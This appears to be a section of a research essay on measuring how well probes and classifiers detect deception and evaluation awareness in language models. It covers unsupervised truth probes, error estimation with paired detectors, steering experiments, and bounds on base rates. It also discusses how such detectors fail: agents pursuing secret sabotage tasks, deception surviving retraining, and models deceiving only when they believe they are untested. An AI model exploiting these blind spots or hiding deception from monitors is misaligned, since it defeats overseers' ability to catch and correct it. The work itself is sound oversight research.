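Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a probe that learns from consistency instead of labels. They take a question and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Exactly one of the two is true. If the probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, it should satisfy p₊ = 1 − p₋. The training minimises

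(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises inconsistency. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would be consistent but useless. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Before training, the method subtracts the average activation of each version so that the probe can't just rely on whether the text ends in "yes" or "no".

A method without labels was attractive because it might find what the model represents as true. Labels from people teach a probe what people consider true, which may be different.

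Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy the conditions as well as truth does. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. Its two outputs always add up to 1 and are always confident, so the penalty is zero. For 100 questions, 2¹⁰⁰ different sets of answers have zero penalty, and only one of them is correct on every question.

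A linear probe can't produce all of these, so which one it finds depends on what is prominent in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words at random to each text, the probe often predicted which word had been added. When the text included a character's opinion, the probe could learn to predict that opinion. This is a serious weakness for detecting strategic deception, because a model that is deceiving someone has to represent what that person believes as well as what is true.

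A probe and its opposite also satisfy the conditions equally well, because swapping p₊ and p₋ leaves the penalty unchanged. Someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". *How well do truth probes generalise?*, which compared eight ways to build truth probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, used labels to decide this, even for the methods it classed as unsupervised.

That comparison covered about 1,500 probes, trained on 18 datasets and each tested on all of them. Methods that used labels did only slightly better. From the middle layers on, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained on the target dataset. This is a low bar for yes-or-no questions. If the target probe is 90% accurate, a probe with 72% accuracy reaches 80% of that figure, and guessing, with 50% accuracy, reaches 56% of it.

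Training without labels removes the need for labels only in finding the direction. The resulting probe's error rates are still unknown, and Burns and colleagues could show that their probe worked only by testing it on questions with known answers.

### Using two detectors to estimate each other's errors

Medicine has the same problem when no perfect test for a disease exists. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that one can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by applying both to two populations with different base rates.

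Each population has four possible outcomes: both tests positive, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four shares add up to 1, so each population provides three independent numbers, and the two populations together provide six. There are also six unknowns: two base rates, two sensitivities and two specificities.

Suppose detectors A and B produce these results on two sets of replies.

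| | Both flag | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 6.05% | 10.95% | 5.45% | 77.55% |
| Population 2 | 28.25% | 16.75% | 9.25% | 45.75% |

If the detectors err independently, they agree more often than chance only because both respond to the concept. The covariance of their verdicts (the share flagged by both, minus the product of the two flag rates) is then p(1 − p)γ_Aγ_B. Between the two populations, A's flag rate rises from 17% to 45%, so γ_A(p₂ − p₁) = 0.28. B's rises from 11.5% to 37.5%, so γ_B(p₂ − p₁) = 0.26. Multiplying the two gives γ_Aγ_B(p₂ − p₁)² = 0.0728.

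Dividing each covariance by this product removes the γs:

p₁(1 − p₁)/(p₂ − p₁)² = 0.04095/0.0728 = 0.5625,

p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)² = 0.11375/0.0728 = 1.5625.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (1 − p₁ − p₂)/(p₂ − p₁) = 1, so p₂ is 50%. Substituting this into the first equation gives p₁ = 10%. Then γ_A is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70, and the remaining rates follow. The whole calculation uses no labeled replies, and it gives A a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 10%, and B a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 5%.

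A mirror-image solution, with base rates of 90% and 50%, makes both detectors worse than chance. Ruling it out requires a little outside knowledge. The method also requires error rates to be the same in both populations, so we can't use instructed lies as one population and ordinary conversations as the other, even though that would be convenient.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to satisfy. Two probes trained on the same labels tend to learn the same spurious features and make the same mistakes. Suppose half of B's false positives are also false positives of A, instead of the tenth expected by chance. The method then attributes the extra agreement to the concept. It estimates base rates of 13.8% and 52.1% instead of 10% and 50%, and a false positive rate for B of 2.1% instead of 5%. The relative error is larger for rare concepts. If the true base rates were 1% and 10%, the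 estimates would be 5.2% and 13.8%.

The data would not reveal this, because six equations for six unknowns leave no extra equation to check the solution against. Adding populations doesn't help as long as the error rates and the overlap stay the same, because the wrong solution fits each new population exactly.

In the extreme case, the probes measure something other than the intended concept. Kumar's probes on Gemma seemed to detect the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model obeyed it. Two perfect detectors of that instruction would always agree, so the method would give both an error rate of zero. It estimates error rates for whatever hidden condition explains the agreement, which may not be the intended one.

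It is safer to use detectors that work in different ways, such as the probe and text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues combined. Adding a third detector also allows a check, since three detectors and two populations give 14 equations for 8 unknowns. But a probe, a text classifier and a judge of the model's reasoning could still all label a lie as honest if it is well hidden from each of them.

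### Changing the activations

In causal experiments, researchers can test a direction without relying on labels for the concept. They add the direction to the model's activations, or remove it, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If adding a "this is a test" direction makes the model behave as it does in tests, the direction is related to recognising tests.

Donnelly and colleagues tried this with the direction from contrasting prompts. Pushing towards evaluation raised the rate of the section sign on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2%. This was their most effective direction for steering, but its median AUROC as a detector was 0.485, which is no better than chance.

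Luikham found a similar split. The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, but a probe for spontaneous deception at that token had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53, so the activations there hardly predicted whether the model would go on to deceive. Adding a direction derived from instructed deception at the same token raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100.

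Both results make sense if we distinguish the effect of pushing activations along a direction from how they normally vary along it. A hard push can make the model start a deception that it would otherwise have begun later or not at all. Detection, however, depends on whether the activations differ between prompts without any push.

Such experiments also need a control. When Luikham pushed the model away from fabrication, 97% or 86% of fabricated replies became honest, depending on the direction used. But pushing equally hard in random directions also made 35% of them honest, so part of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model.

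Researchers could use causal effects as labels, counting a reply as evaluation-aware if it changes when they push the model towards "deployment". Donnelly and colleagues' data suggest that this method would miss most cases. The push lowered the rate of the sign on MMLU from 99.7% to 90.6%, so the method would label about nine answers in 100 as aware. But a sentence in the system prompt saying that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to 0.1%, so almost all the answers depended on what the model took the situation to be.

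A causal effect is good evidence that a direction isn't just a by-product of the labelled texts, but it can't be used to correct a flag rate because it doesn't provide a sensitivity or a specificity.

### How far known errors can bound unknown ones

The problem is only partly circular, because a range for each error rate is enough to turn a flag rate into a range of base rates. The estimated base rate is p = (q − f)/(α₁ − f), where q is the flag rate, f is the false positive rate and α₁ is the true positive rate. This estimate is highest when f and α₁ are both as low as possible, and lowest when both are as high as possible.

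In the answer-key test, the transformer probe had false positive rates of 0% to 7% and sensitivities of 53% to 97% on most models. If a new population falls within these ranges and the probe flags 10% of it, the base rate is at least

(0.10 − 0.07)/(0.97 − 0.07) = 3.3%

and at most 0.10/0.53 = 18.9%. The range is wide, but it excludes zero. If the probe flags only 5%, the lower limit is zero, because false positives alone could explain the flags, and the upper limit is 9.4%.

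The upper limit on the base rate depends on the lowest plausible sensitivity. On one of the models in the political test, a linear probe caught only 17% of the false answers. If a new kind of deception could be that hard to detect, a flag rate of 10% would be compatible with a base rate of 59%.

The claim that a new kind of case falls within the known range needs justification. One justification is that the new kind is no more unusual than the k kinds already labelled, so all k + 1 are equally likely to be the hardest. The chance that the new kind is the hardest is then 1/(k + 1). For the eight models with hidden goals in *Telling FIBS*, this means an 11% chance that a ninth would have an AUROC below 0.63, the lowest of the eight. Reducing the chance to 5% takes 19 labelled kinds. Labelling more replies of the same kinds doesn't reduce it.

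It also helps to choose a concept that can be labelled from a record of what the model did. *Telling FIBS* gave AI agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger's account while repaying the user's friends. A judge could read the transcript and label each step as serving one task or the other. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on the largest Qwen model, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that reads only the agent's actions. Steps before the agent turned to the secret task counted as negatives, even though the system prompt already contained the secret instruction, so a probe that only recognised the instruction would have done badly on them. The labels can't establish with certainty what the agent believed or intended, but they can be used to measure error rates for detecting hidden sabotage.

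Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors developed on simple cases work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that the detectors will fail. They say a developer would need evidence that a detector works before taking a costly step such as pausing a deployment.

There are also reasons to expect the most worrying cases to fall outside the known range. If a developer retrains a model whenever a probe flags it, the deception that survives will be the kinds the probe misses. And if a model deceives only when it believes nobody is testing it, the labelled cases would all come from situations it recognised as tests, so the error rates would be measured on a different population from the one that matters.
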